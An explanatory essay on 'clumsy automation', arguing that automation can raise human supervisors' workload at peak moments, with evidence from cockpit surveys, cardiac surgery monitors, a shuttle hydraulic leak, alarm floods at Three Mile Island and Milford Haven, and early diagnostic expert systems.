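# Why automation can overload its human overseers in a crisis, and what that means for AI

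## Workload, supervision and why timing matters

Automation gives a machine work that people used to do, but it seldom removes the people. An airliner on autopilot still carries pilots, a chemical plant under computer control still has operators in its control room, and someone usually checks the output of an AI agent (a system that uses software tools to pursue a goal through a series of actions). On most days these supervisors have less to do than the workers who once did the job by hand. Their employers must then decide how much human capacity to keep for the day the machine fails.

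Workload on an ordinary day is a poor guide to workload in an emergency. In *Human factors*, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, advises companies to assess workload for emergencies as well as for normal operation.

### Measuring workload

Workload is how much a task demands relative to the time and attention a person has for it. An alarm adds more to an operator's workload when five others also need answering than when the operator has a free minute. Researchers agree on this general idea but on little else. *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?* (Babaei, Dingler and colleagues, 2025) cites a count of 68 definitions of workload.

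The most concrete measure of workload is the time a task requires divided by the time available for it. Stone, Gulick and Gabriel, in *Use of Task Timeline Analysis to Assess Crew Workload*, explain how the Douglas Aircraft Company applied it to cockpit design. They divide a flight into segments at milestones such as the release of the brakes or the climb through 1,000 feet. The aircraft's performance determines how long each segment lasts, which is the time available. They then list everything a crew member must do in the segment, down to moving a hand to a switch, and add up the seconds, which they take from sources such as trials in a mock-up, video of real flights and stopwatch timings of speech. A pilot with 45 seconds of work in a one-minute segment has a workload of 75%. Above 100%, the work does not fit in the time available. The sum assumes that actions happen one at a time, though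 a pilot can listen while turning a knob, so it somewhat overstates the load. It probably understates mental work, which a stopwatch doesn't capture, and much of the work in an emergency is figuring out what has gone wrong.

Other researchers measure workload by asking the person doing the task. Hart and Staveland (1988), in *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, defined workload as the burden on an operator of reaching a given level of performance, which depends on the operator's skill and the circumstances as well as on the task. In their questionnaire, the NASA-TLX, people rate the mental, physical and time demands of a task, their own effort and frustration, and how well they think they did, and the six ratings are combined into one score. It became the standard instrument, but it is hard to use for staffing because nobody knows what score is too high. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task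 Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, reviewed 550 studies and thought the field was a long way from a usable "redline". She also noted that a dull monitoring task can get a very high rating. Babaei and colleagues add that the scores are not evenly spaced, so an 80 does not mean a third more workload than a 60. In their experiment, they found little evidence that the NASA-TLX and a newer questionnaire measured the same thing.

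NASA does set limits on another workload scale, the Bedford scale. *Cognitive Workload Assessment Methods* (2023) prescribes it for the final check of a spacecraft design. Operators rate from 1 to 10 how much spare mental capacity a task left them, where 10 means that they had to abandon it. NASA allows ratings of up to 3 for nominal tasks, which are the frequent or critical ones, and up to 6 for off-nominal tasks, and it wants testers to include worst-case conditions. A design that meets the limit for nominal tasks can therefore still fail the check if an off-nominal task is rated above 6.

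A third approach is to give people a second task and measure how much worse they do at it as the workload rises. In the NASA research behind *Time estimation as a secondary task to measure workload*, people tried to mark out a set interval of time, and their intervals grew longer and more erratic as the experimenters added flying tasks. Hancock (2013), in *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, used a similar method to test how automating one task affects the others. Twelve pilots in a simulator had to hold a flight path, reset lights and gauges that strayed from normal, and find and fire on ground targets. Hancock automated only the targeting. In one condition the computer did all of it, and in another the pilot kept the decision to fire. Both kinds of automation reduced errors in holding the flight path, which suggests that both freed some capacity.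 But the pilots reset the lights and gauges faster when they still fired the weapon themselves than when the computer did all the targeting. Hancock's explanation is that a fully automated task becomes one more thing to monitor. The sample is small, and the monitoring was compulsory because he had told the pilots to count the computer's hits, but many real supervisors are also told to monitor the automation.

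### Supervisory control

Those pilots were exercising supervisory control over the targeting, in which a machine does the task and a person monitors it, adjusts it and takes over when needed. Wiener and Curry (1980), in *Flight-Deck Automation*, saw airline pilots moving into this role and worried about how it competes with everything else in a cockpit. Monitoring usually comes second to whatever demands attention at the moment. In December 1972, the crew of an Eastern Airlines L-1011 near Miami had the autopilot holding their altitude while they dealt with a landing-gear light that had failed to come on. Supervising the autopilot took almost no effort on a normal flight, but the crew were too absorbed in the light to notice the autopilot disengage, and the aircraft descended slowly into the ground.

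The best-known account of what can go wrong in this arrangement is *Ironies of Automation* (1983) by Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. It is mainly about process plants, with some examples from cockpits. She starts with a designer who regards the operator as unreliable and inefficient and automates whatever can be automated. The operator is left with what she called "an arbitrary collection of tasks", which nobody chose for how well people do them.

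One of these tasks is monitoring, but people cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. Designers therefore add alarms, and then someone has to notice when the alarms stop working. Checking the computer's decisions is harder still. The company installed the computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, so no person can verify its decisions as it makes them.

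The operator must also take over when the automation cannot handle a situation, but no longer gets practice at controlling the process by hand. A practised operator moves a process to a new setting with a few well-timed actions, while someone who has only watched for a long time may overshoot, correct and overshoot again, and each correction adds work. Knowledge of the plant also fades with disuse. Operators also need a feel for what the process is doing right now. In manual plants, they would come in fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get it, but an emergency leaves no time for that.

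When an operator has to step in, something is already wrong and the right actions are unusual. Bainbridge argued that the operator therefore needs to be more skilled and less busy than average, but automation tends to make operators less skilled and busier. She added that the most successful systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the largest investment in training.

Her paper draws on scattered studies, some of which are evidence against its argument. In one, people controlled a single simple process better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. In another, pilots with an autopilot planned more during an aircraft emergency, apparently because they no longer had to steer. Automation can evidently reduce people's workload in a crisis. But Bainbridge also cited a case in which a computer aid made performance worse, because the operators still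 made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well.

Early reports that pilots lost skills through lack of practice were anecdotal. Wiener and Curry heard from instructors who saw weaker manual flying in pilots of highly automated jets, and from a training manager who blamed complacency and had doubled these pilots' en route training time. They knew of no accident that investigators had attributed to lost flying skill. Experiments on the question came later. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review of three fields that depend heavily on technology, found that the ironies remained although the machines had become faster and more reliable. Friedrichsen's *AI and the ironies of automation* extends the argument to experts who now check the work of AI agents. He reasons by analogy, and at the time of writing he thought it was too early for any loss of skill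 to show.

### Average and peak

Much of Bainbridge's argument depends on when the work arrives, which an average doesn't show. In this invented example, 1% of a job's hours are abnormal. The figures are the share of one person's time that the work fills.

| | Routine hours | Abnormal hours | Average over all hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual work | 60% | 90% | 60.3% |
| Automated work | 20% | 130% | 21.1% |

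Each average weights the routine figure by 0.99 and the abnormal figure by 0.01. By the averages in the last column, automation removes almost two thirds of the work, saving 784 hours of labour over a working year of 2,000 hours. But 20 of those hours are abnormal, and with automation they bring 26 hours of work. One person could just keep up with the manual job during those 20 hours, but the automated job leaves six hours of work late or undone when delay is likely to do the most harm.

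Going by the average, a manager might save further by giving one person four of these automated jobs, for an average load of about 84%. An abnormal hour in just one of them would then raise the load to 190%, with 130% from that job and 20% from each of the other three.

Wiener and Curry had already proposed the remedy as a design rule that automation should keep peak demand from becoming excessive. Wiener later coined the term "clumsy automation" for automation that breaks this rule by saving work in quiet periods and adding it in busy or critical ones.

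Studies can miss a peak in workload for the same reason that managers do. Researchers often collect a single rating at the end of a task, and Staveland, Hart and Yeh, in *Memory and Subjective Workload Assessment*, report earlier work in which such ratings matched the average workload of the whole task. In their own experiment, twenty people solved sums and steered a cursor to a target while the difficulty changed. When asked about one stretch of the task, they gave ratings that reflected how hard it had been. So people can report on the worst ten minutes of a flight if someone asks about those ten minutes. It is still unclear what they report when nobody specifies a period. Ballard and Stewart (2025), in *Comparing Post-Run and Retrospective Minute-by-Minute Workload Scores*, set out to learn whether a NASA-TLX score from the end of a long simulator run reflects the peak or an aggregate.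 Until that is clear, a lower score for an automated cockpit is weak evidence that its busiest moments became easier.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

The 130% is an assumption, so the arithmetic doesn't show that real automation behaves like the invented job. People who find the figure plausible are usually thinking of several different things.

They may mean that the work itself grows in a crisis. Workload rises in the manual job too, from 60% to 90%. Testing this claim requires tracking the work through real or simulated emergencies. If only this claim is true, automation does not cause the peak, and an employer needs extra people for crises with or without it.

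A stronger claim is that automation adds to this growth in workload. It can create new tasks, such as finding out what the machine is doing, giving it new instructions or checking its advice. To test this, researchers have to compare the same abnormal event with and without the automation. A record of an overwhelmed crew in an automated cockpit is not enough, because the crew might have been just as busy without the automation.

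A separate claim is that people have become less able to meet the demand. The tasks can stay the same but take longer because the operator is out of practice or has lost track of the situation. This could account for the whole rise from 90% to 130%, if tasks that take a practised operator 54 minutes take an unpractised one 78. A fair test would give both operators the same emergency and change nothing else. Practice might bring the 78 minutes back towards 54, but it would help much less with tasks that the automation itself had created.

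## Clumsy automation: what the term means and the evidence for it

In the 1980s Earl Wiener, a human factors researcher at the University of Miami, studied airline crews moving to "glass cockpits", where screens replace many of the dials and a flight computer can steer the aircraft along a stored route. Slides from a workshop on satellite ground systems, GSAW (2013), quote his complaint that badly applied automation in some of these cockpits delayed pilots in busy periods, when they were "least able to deal with" it.

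*Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) defines Wiener's term "clumsy automation" as automation that helps people most when their workload is low and burdens them most when it is high. The book also considers whether people can still manage their own workload. Skilled workers prepare for busy periods by doing tasks early, so automation is especially likely to be clumsy when it creates a task that nobody can do in advance.

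### A late runway change

Pilots type their route into the flight computer before the aircraft leaves the gate. The computer can then guide the aircraft from shortly after takeoff until it has landed, and the crew have little navigation to do during the hours of cruise.

A few minutes before landing, a controller may assign a different runway, perhaps because the wind has shifted. The stored route is now wrong. One pilot has to find the right pages on a small keyboard-and-screen unit, remember the entry format, type in the new approach and check it, all while the aircraft descends and the controller may be giving further instructions. The pilots also need to know what the autopilot will do next. The flight computer that Woods and colleagues describe had at least five modes for changing altitude, and it sometimes switched modes without any action by the crew. Pilots tended to miss these changes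 during a busy descent.

The same typing is easy in cruise. *An Evaluation of Automation for Flight Path Management in Transport Category Aircraft*, Chandra's 1989 MIT thesis, explains that it is dangerous on approach because one pilot is typing and the other is flying, so neither is free to look out for other aircraft. Some airlines banned reprogramming at low altitude for this reason.

The crew can also stop using the flight computer and control the aircraft more directly, for example by dialling in a heading and an altitude. Pilots called this "escaping" from the computer. It spares them the typing, but they lose the computer's help with the route just when the route has changed.

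A crew's ability to go back to flying manually limits how much harm clumsy automation can do. If switching back had no drawbacks, an automated cockpit would never have to be busier than a manual one. But a crew may spend a minute typing before they realise that they won't finish in time, and they may be out of practice at flying without the computer.

Air traffic controllers can reduce some of the crew's workload. The Australian Bureau of Air Safety Investigation's *Advanced Technology Aircraft Safety Survey Report* (1998) describes an example from Sydney. When controllers told a crew circling in a holding pattern to fly directly to the next point on the route, the crew had to make several keystrokes on the flight computer, which delayed the turn. Some controllers therefore gave the crew a heading first and named the next point only once the aircraft was pointing towards it.

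### What does not count as clumsy automation

Even a perfectly reliable flight computer would need new instructions after a runway change, so the extra work in the runway example doesn't come from a breakdown. Wiener, in *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit*, reported that the equipment was highly reliable and worked as advertised. More reliable equipment would prevent the extra work caused by an autopilot failing just before landing, but not the work of reprogramming the computer.

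Complacency is also a different problem. A complacent supervisor trusts the automation and checks it too little, whereas clumsy automation gives the supervisor too much to do. The autopilot added almost nothing to the workload of the Eastern Airlines crew near Miami, so their accident is a poor example of clumsy automation. The two problems can occur together, since a pilot who is busy typing has less attention for monitoring.

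Clumsy automation often has a poor interface, but not every device with a poor interface is an example of it. Woods and colleagues mention the digital alarm clock, which people can set twelve hours wrong by confusing a.m. and p.m. This is a design flaw, but not clumsy automation, because the owner sets the clock at leisure. The cockpit and hospital devices they discuss more or less met the usual guidelines for making data legible and accessible, and their faults became apparent only when people used them under pressure. A usability test at a quiet desk would probably miss such faults, and Woods and colleagues add that designers often build new technology around textbook situations.

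A system that adds work at the busiest time but removes even more is harder to classify. Suppose a ten-minute approach involves seven minutes of work without the automation, a workload of 70%. The automation removes three of those minutes and adds one minute of typing, so the workload falls to 50%. Calling this system clumsy because of the typing would mean applying the term to a great deal of useful automation. The term is more useful if it covers only automation that adds more work to the busy period than it removes.

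Even then, the answer depends on the period measured. Suppose the minute of typing falls within the two minutes after a runway change, when the crew already have 90 seconds of other work that the automation does not reduce. They then have 150 seconds of work to do in 120 seconds, a workload of 125%. The system has made the approach easier as a whole but overloaded the crew in the middle of it. The ten-minute figure is the right one to use if the typing can wait, but the two-minute figure matters more if the crew have to do it at once.

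### What pilots reported

*Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* (Wiener, 1989) reports a three-year study of crews at two US airlines who flew the Boeing 757. Wiener asked the crews what they thought of the automation and how the aircraft compared with earlier ones they had flown. They were enthusiastic about flying it, but had mixed feelings about how automation affected their workload, their errors and their ability to manage the flight. Wiener wrote that workload may increase or decrease. Pilots had less physical work but a lot of planning, choosing and monitoring to do, and less time to look outside near airports.

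In *Pilot Attitudes Toward Automation* (1998), Hutchins, Holder and Hayward repeated part of the study at a different airline. They took 15 of the 36 statements in Wiener's questionnaire, added one of their own, and sent 2,909 surveys to pilots of the Boeing 757 and the 767, which has a nearly identical cockpit. They received 562 usable replies (19%). Pilots scored each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table paraphrases the four statements most directly about workload.

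| Statement | Average score in 1998 | Comparison with Wiener's pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Automation frees me to manage the flight | 3.79 | More agreement in 1998 |
| Automation helps me stay ahead of the aircraft | 3.51 | More agreement in 1998 |
| Setting up the automation takes more time than flying by hand would | 3.17 | Wiener's pilots leaned towards disagreement, the 1998 pilots towards agreement |
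| Automation does not reduce workload, because there is more to monitor | 2.69 | Wiener's pilots split almost evenly, the 1998 pilots leaned towards disagreement |

The 1998 pilots were more positive on three of these statements but more negative about set-up time, the item closest to Wiener's idea of clumsy automation. Hutchins and colleagues suggest this may be because the airlines had different policies, or because air traffic became so dense over the decade that crews had to reprogram the computer more often in flight.

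Lack of practice is unlikely to explain the change in answers about set-up time. The 1998 pilots had a median of 2,570 hours on the aircraft, against 1,100 for Wiener's, and within the 1998 group those with more hours in automated aircraft were less likely to complain about set-up time. Greater experience should therefore have led to fewer complaints. Denser traffic would fit the runway example well, but the survey cannot separate its effect from that of a difference in airline policy.

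The 1998 answers about set-up time formed two clusters, pilots who agreed and pilots who disagreed. A pilot's home base was a weak predictor of attitudes, although Hutchins and colleagues had thought it might matter because bases differ in the kind of flying they do. Rank mattered somewhat more. Captains disagreed less strongly than first officers with the claim that automation does not reduce workload, with average scores of 2.85 and 2.56.

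None of the four statements specifies a phase of flight. A pilot thinking of six hours over the ocean could give the opposite answer to one thinking of the last ten minutes into a crowded airport, and both could be right. The average answer could therefore be favourable even if automation makes the approach to landing harder.

The Australian survey had separate statements about emergencies and total workload. The Bureau of Air Safety Investigation distributed 5,023 forms through airlines in the Asia-Pacific region and got 1,268 back by the deadline, about 25%. The form had 42 statements to agree or disagree with, four of them on workload, and space for comments. The Bureau grouped the comments on workload under two headings, one for reduced workload and one for workload that was "mixed/rearranged/altered". The second heading suggests that some pilots thought automation had changed their work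 without simply reducing it, but the comments cannot show how many pilots found their work harder when workload peaked.

The Australian answers also show that part of a crew's workload comes from outside the cockpit. Only 40% of the pilots were satisfied with how well controllers knew their aircraft, while 36% were dissatisfied. Pilots often pointed out that a modern jet cannot always slow down and descend at the same time, so an instruction to do both gives them a problem to solve. The Bureau also listed late runway changes among the events in which pilots had difficulty following a controller's instructions.

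### A new monitor in cardiac surgery

The best direct observations come from hospitals. In many heart operations, a cardiopulmonary bypass machine does the work of the patient's heart and lungs. One of the most demanding times for the anaesthetist is when the patient comes off the machine and the heart has to take over again. For *Adapting to new technology in the operating room*, Cook and Woods (1996) observed 22 chest and heart operations, most of them with bypass, in which anaesthetists used a new computerised monitor. The monitor showed readings on one screen that separate devices used to display.

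Cook, Woods and their colleagues had described the monitor's effects in an earlier paper, *Cognitive consequences of clumsy automation on high workload, high consequence human performance*, in the proceedings of NASA's *Fourth Annual Workshop on Space Operations Applications and Research (SOAR '90)* (1991). At critical times, anaesthetists need to follow a patient's blood pressure while they measure cardiac output, the amount of blood the heart pumps. With the old equipment they could see both at once. On the new monitor, opening the cardiac output window automatically removed the blood pressure graph, so they had to switch back and forth between the two, often while the patient was coming off bypass. They could not rely on the numerical readings, because these were averages that lagged 20 to 30 seconds behind a sudden change in pressure. Each measurement of cardiac output also took longer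 than before.

Setting up the monitor took between 20 and 60 keypresses across at least seven menu branches. It had to be done as the patient entered the operating room, when the anaesthetist was already busy, so technicians took over the job. Sometimes the monitor crashed during an operation, and someone had to repeat the whole set-up at a critical time. The crash was an ordinary breakdown, but the long set-up made it more disruptive.

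The staff adapted the monitor where they could. They wanted each reading to stay in a fixed place, as it had on the old equipment. When the monitor was tracking only one blood pressure, the pressure graph covered other readings. Technicians found that if they plugged in extra pressure sensors that were not connected to the patient, the monitor would reserve screen space for them. The graph then covered that empty space and left the real readings visible. The staff also kept using the old heart-rhythm monitor.

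Where the staff could not change the monitor, they changed their routines, doing as much of the menu work as possible in quiet periods and learning fixed sequences of keypresses so that they wouldn't get lost. They had to work out a change to the monitor's layout only once, but they had to switch between windows in every operation. They got faster at switching, but it remained an extra task. Measuring cardiac output had also become slower and more awkward, which gave them a reason to do it less often. If they did, one effect of the monitor might be missing information about the patient, which a workload questionnaire would not detect.

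These adaptations can hide the problem from the people who could fix it. A designer who visits after a few months sees staff using the monitor smoothly and may not realise how much the staff have had to adjust to make that possible.

Woods and colleagues describe a second device from cardiac surgery, a pump that controls the flow of drugs for blood pressure and heart rate. Anaesthetists might have up to six of these pumps ready for an operation. The pumps were supposed to save work by controlling the flow precisely. Staff used them most intensively as the patient came off bypass, which was also when the pumps gave the most alarms and were most burdensome to troubleshoot. Different messages could refer to the same fault. In a series of incidents, a pump delivered a drug while the anaesthetist thought it was off. The anaesthetists treated the changes in the patient without recognising the cause,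 and no patient came to harm. Poor feedback explains much of this, but the timing of the alarms fits the definition of clumsy automation.

Some computers in the operating room don't add to peak workload. *The effect of electronic record keeping and transesophageal echocardiography* (1997) reports on anaesthetists who used an electronic record-keeping system during heart surgery. The system saved a modest amount of time before bypass began and had no effect on vigilance or on several measures of workload. The anaesthetists' workload was higher when they used an ultrasound probe to image the heart, which gave them more information but also another task.

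### The comparison that is missing

The surveys record opinions, and most pilots did not reply. Those with strong feelings about automation may have been more likely to answer, though it is hard to tell which way that would bias the results. The hospital observations are stronger evidence because the researchers watched the extra tasks occur at critical moments, and the old equipment gives a rough comparison. But we cannot tell how common the problem is from 22 operations with one type of monitor, which the staff were still learning to use.

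Neither kind of study compares the same emergency with and without the automation. Woods and colleagues point out that any trouble brings extra monitoring, thinking and communication, and these studies cannot separate that from the work the device adds. A researcher could give comparable crews the same late runway change in a simulator, let only some of them use the flight computer, and record how long each task took and which tasks they missed. Hancock's targeting experiment came close, but it tested steady work rather than a sudden change of plan. Experiments in which researchers deliberately make the automation fail mostly test how well people take over.

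The evidence shows that clumsy automation exists. Automation gave people new tasks at critical moments, and they went to some trouble to avoid those tasks. It remains unclear how often the automation adds more work at those moments than it saves.

### Are automated aircraft safer anyway?

One objection is that automation has made flying safer overall. The Bureau of Air Safety Investigation accepted this in the introduction to its survey, where it wrote that new technology had generally benefited safety and efficiency while creating new difficulties. *Advanced Cockpit Technology In the Real World* (Orlady, 1991) discussed follow-up calls that staff made to pilots who had filed incident reports about problems in automated aircraft. Orlady, a retired airline captain, argued that automation can play an important part in increasing safety if designers integrate it properly with the people who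 use it.

Many pilots came to agree. Wiener, Chute and Moses, whose study appears in the Flight Safety Foundation's *Glass Cockpits* (1999), surveyed Continental Airlines pilots who were training for the 757. Ninety-nine pilots answered all three rounds of questions over more than a year. They were generally positive about automation, which the researchers attributed partly to its record by then, but still worried about having enough time to look outside.

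The safety record is a good reason to keep the flight computer. It also suggests that crews, airlines and controllers usually cope with the extra work, since late runway changes are part of ordinary flying. But it does not show that automation has made the busiest moments easier, because total accidents can fall while accidents in busy phases rise. Suppose older aircraft had ten accidents over some number of flights, seven in quiet phases and three in busy ones, and automated aircraft had six over the same number of flights, two in quiet phases and four in busy ones. Accidents would have fallen by 40% overall but become more frequent in busy phases. Newer aircraft also differ from older ones in ways other than automation, so the overall improvement is not all due to the flight computer.

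Despite the overall record, the US aviation regulator decided to review the human factors of modern cockpits after a crash at Nagoya in 1994, according to the aviation journalist David Learmount. A pilot in that crash had tried to overpower the autopilot. The review found that pilots often had a poor understanding of what the automation was doing. Most said they had learned to handle it mainly on the job, and becoming competent took about a year of airline flying. The Nagoya crash is weak evidence for clumsy automation because it involved a struggle against the autopilot rather than a burst of reprogramming. Accident figures would be more direct evidence if they compared how similar aircraft, with and without a flight computer, fared after a late change of plan.

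## Why demands rise as an abnormal event unfolds

A late runway change gives a crew one task, which they finish or abandon within minutes, but an equipment fault can keep creating new tasks for hours, because one failure leads to others and more and more people need to know about them. Woods and Patterson (2000), in *How Unexpected Events Produce An Escalation Of Cognitive And Coordinative Demands*, call this process escalation. They based the idea on real and simulated incidents in many fields where people supervise machines.

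### How the work grows

Escalation starts in the equipment, because the parts of a plant depend on one another and a fault in one part disturbs the rest. If a pump that circulates cooling water stops, the flow drops, the equipment it was cooling heats up, and the pressure rises in a tank further along. The operator now has three abnormal readings and may soon have more, although only the pump has failed.

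The operator has to think of explanations for these readings and test them as new readings come in. The operator must also protect the equipment, often before anyone is sure what is wrong with it. Each action changes the readings too, so if the pressure falls after the operator opens a valve, the cause may be the valve or a new leak. The operator may also have to change plans for the next few hours.

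Other people then become involved, some because they know things the operator doesn't and others because they run equipment that the fault may affect. They can take over part of the work, but first someone has to tell them what has happened, and that is usually the operator, who is already the busiest. If eight people each want a three-minute explanation, the operator spends 24 minutes explaining.

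Much of this work involves displays and computers, which take some effort to use. Five keystrokes to open a screen hardly matter on a quiet day, but in an emergency the operator may need that screen every minute and have no time to spare. Woods and Patterson see this as part of the explanation for clumsy automation.

A late or mistaken response may also let the fault spread, which creates more work and delays the next response further. Acting too quickly can sometimes have the same effect. The peak workload is therefore hard to predict from a list of tasks drawn up in advance, like the Douglas Aircraft Company's, because the number of tasks depends partly on how well people are keeping up.

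Woods and Patterson generalise from cases and do not measure how fast the work grows or estimate how often faults escalate. Researchers have more reason to study an incident that grew than one an operator fixed in two minutes, so the cases they know best may be unusual.

### A leak on the space shuttle

Woods and Patterson's main example is a hydraulic leak during a shuttle launch. Several minutes into the ascent, a flight controller on the ground noticed an unexpected drop in the hydraulic fluid of an auxiliary power unit, one of the machines that powered the shuttle's hydraulics. The controllers responsible for mechanical systems recognised a leak at once. To decide whether to abort the ascent, they quickly calculated the leak rate. It was below the existing abort limit, and the shuttle continued to orbit.

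Whether to abort was the most urgent decision of the incident, but also one of the easiest, because the symptoms were clear and someone had already worked out how large a leak would justify an abort. Much of the work came after that decision.

The controllers told the flight director and the rest of the team about the leak. They also needed a plan before the ascent ended, and their aims of keeping the hydraulic systems as safe as possible and learning more about the fault conflicted. The team decided to shut down the power units in a different order from the planned one, because this would give them more information. They had to decide before the shutdown, since they could not change the order afterwards. Then they had to pass the new plan on to the astronauts.

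After that, controllers whose own systems were at risk from the leak wanted details, and so did the engineers who had designed the power units. The mechanical controllers and the engineers held several meetings about what else might go wrong and whether to change later parts of the mission, including a planned docking with the Mir space station and the return to Earth. Some questions the team thought it had settled came up again. Mission control kept staff on call for such events, and more people came in to share the work and supply specialist knowledge.

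"Voice loops", shared audio channels on which controllers could overhear one another, probably saved the mechanical controllers a lot of briefing time. Many colleagues learned about the leak and the new plan by listening while the mechanical controllers spoke to the flight director and the astronauts.

This case is good evidence that work grows in a crisis even when people have good tools. The voice loops saved work, but a large team still had plenty to do. The case is not evidence that automation makes the growth worse, because mission control would have needed extra people for a leak like this one however well its computers were designed.

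### Alarm floods

In a chemical plant or refinery, an early sign of escalation is often a burst of alarms. An alarm should tell the operator about a problem that needs action. It usually goes off when one measurement passes a limit, so the stopped cooling pump could set off separate alarms for flow, temperature and pressure.

In an alarm flood, alarms arrive faster than the operator can deal with them. The usual threshold is more than ten alarms in ten minutes for one operator, and the flood ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), from the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) Safety Centre, takes these definitions from a 2016 US standard and a British industry guide. The international standard's limit for abnormal operation is close to this, at fewer than ten alarms in the first ten minutes (IChemE, 2021). The current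 edition of that standard, the IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), has only minor technical changes and uses separate measures for average rates, peak rates and floods.

Ten alarms in ten minutes is already a lot of work. The IChemE Safety Centre expects an operator to need about ten minutes, on average, to assess an alarm, act on it and see the process recover. Ten unrelated alarms would therefore take 100 minutes, a workload of 1,000% if they all arrive within ten minutes. The true figure is lower because the operator spends part of that time waiting. Still, an operator can keep up only if many of the alarms have the same cause, so that one action deals with several of them, or if some need no action. Sorting the alarms into these groups adds to the work.

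A plant can meet its targets for ordinary days and still have a severe alarm flood. The centre recommends an average of about one alarm every ten minutes and less than 1% of the time in flood. A day has 144 ten-minute periods, so a plant with 144 alarms in one period and none in the others would average exactly one per period and spend only 0.7% of the day in flood. It would miss only the centre's target of at most ten alarms in the worst ten minutes. The centre warns that most alarm systems fail during a plant upset, when operators need them most.

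According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes of the 1979 accident at the Pennsylvania nuclear plant, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. Some key indicators were in places where the operators could not see them. The Commission thought the control room might be adequate for normal operation but was "seriously deficient under accident conditions".

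The operators also had no instrument that showed directly that the water in the reactor's cooling system was turning into steam. They had to work that out from the pressure and temperature readings while they were already overloaded. Here, a little more automation would have reduced their workload. The Commission believed that a few fairly cheap improvements to the control room would have made the accident much easier to manage.

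The alarms were only part of the problem. The Commission agreed with other investigators that the accident would have been fairly insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on in the early stages. It also blamed confusing procedures and training that had paid too little attention to serious accidents. Thirteen months earlier, an engineer at the reactor's supplier had warned that operators in a similar accident had mistakenly turned off the emergency cooling, but no new instructions followed. With so many causes, we cannot tell how the same operators would have done with ten alarms instead of 100.

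Too many alarms also contributed to the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994. HSE concluded in *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* that the alarms were one of several failures and made the operators' response less effective. The control system showed a control valve as open when it was shut, and the screens gave no proper overview of the process. These two faults would have made diagnosis harder, while the alarms left less time for it. HSE also criticised attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down, because the operators then had to control the process while looking for the fault.

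### Damage or automation?

Both plants had real faults that any crew would have had to deal with. But the number of alarms was partly a result of design, since a different alarm system could have reported the same faults with fewer alarms. So some of the work in these emergencies came from the damage and some from the alarm systems, and it is often hard to separate the two.

In 2010 an engine exploded on Qantas flight 32, an Airbus A380, and caused a series of further faults, which the crew managed successfully. Woltjer, Rankin and colleagues cite the flight in *Investigating flight crew strategies to cope with unexpected events* as an emergency in which the initial threat was foreseeable but its full consequences were not, so the crew had to rely on their own experience.

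Much of the crew's work came from the explosion. In any aircraft, they would have had to keep flying, find out what still worked and plan a landing with what was left. But an Airbus also has a computer that detects faults, displays messages about them and often lists the steps to take. When many systems fail together, the crew have many messages and checklists to work through. Without the messages, the pilots would have had to discover the faults themselves, which might have taken longer, so not all of this work was added by the automation.

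A fairer method is to ask what the crew would have done without each message. A message about a leak they could not otherwise have noticed probably saves them work. A message that repeats an earlier one adds work, and so does a checklist that no longer makes sense because of other damage. A long list of messages could therefore reduce or increase the crew's work overall, and we couldn't tell which from the time spent on checklists. To find out, researchers would need to compare similar crews handling the same damage with different warning systems.

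Simulator experiments by Woltjer and colleagues show how the two kinds of work can mix, although the researchers did not make that comparison themselves. In the first, 12 airline crews flew a simulated Boeing 747 into a shifting wind that forced them to abandon their landing. As they climbed away, the autopilot stopped following the heading they had set. Then a bird strike knocked out one engine and damaged two others, which surged and stalled until the crew reduced those engines' thrust. In the second experiment, 10 crews took off in a simulated Airbus A330. The oil in one engine overheated, and lightning disrupted the controls for engine power.

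The damaged engines would have been a problem in any aircraft, but the automation created some extra work. After the lightning strike, the A330's autothrust, which sets engine power automatically, still worked in modes that kept the power constant, but it switched off or would not engage when the crew wanted it to hold a speed. The experimenters had made up this fault, and no aircraft manual described it. A complete failure would probably have been easier, because the crew would have known at once that they had to set the power by hand. With a partial failure, they first had to find out what the system could still do.

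The crews who did well tended to switch regularly between immediate tasks, such as adjusting their speed, and longer-term goals, such as choosing where to land. Every crew had the automation, so the experiments cannot show how much work it added or saved overall. The experiments also tested automation that had broken down, which is a different problem from clumsy automation.

Pilots describe a similar mixture in real flights. For *Sensemaking following surprise in the cockpit*, Rankin, Woltjer and Field (2016) interviewed 20 airline pilots and collected 48 cases in which something had surprised them. The pilots' difficulties included uncertainty about the automation, conflicting goals and too little time. The researchers treated these accounts as approximate and did not try to quantify them, so we cannot tell which difficulty was most common.

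### Early attempts to automate diagnosis

In the early 1980s, soon after Three Mile Island, the nuclear industry tried to reduce the load on operators by having computers work out what was wrong. According to Woods and Patterson, the systems could not diagnose faults on their own, and when a fault spread, they gave operators even more data to deal with. The industry abandoned the attempt.

Developers in several fields then tried expert systems, AI programs that store specialist knowledge and use it to reach a diagnosis. Users were reluctant to accept a diagnosis without knowing the reasons for it, so developers added an explanation, which the program gave once, after reaching its conclusion. This seemed to work while developers used static problems, in which nothing changed as the user read.

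During a real fault, the program's explanation tended to appear when the operator was already busy, perhaps testing other explanations, dealing with a new failure or trying to tell the effects of the fault from those of a repair. To read the program's output, the operator had to stop this work and compare the diagnosis with readings on other displays, and could miss a new event in the meantime. The program could not detect whether it was a good time to interrupt or whether a shorter message would do, and many operators ignored it.

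Human colleagues usually avoid this problem by sharing their reasoning as they go. An engineer who says early that the pump looks suspicious because the flow dropped first has little left to explain when the diagnosis is complete. The operator can also object before the engineer has spent ten minutes on the wrong idea.

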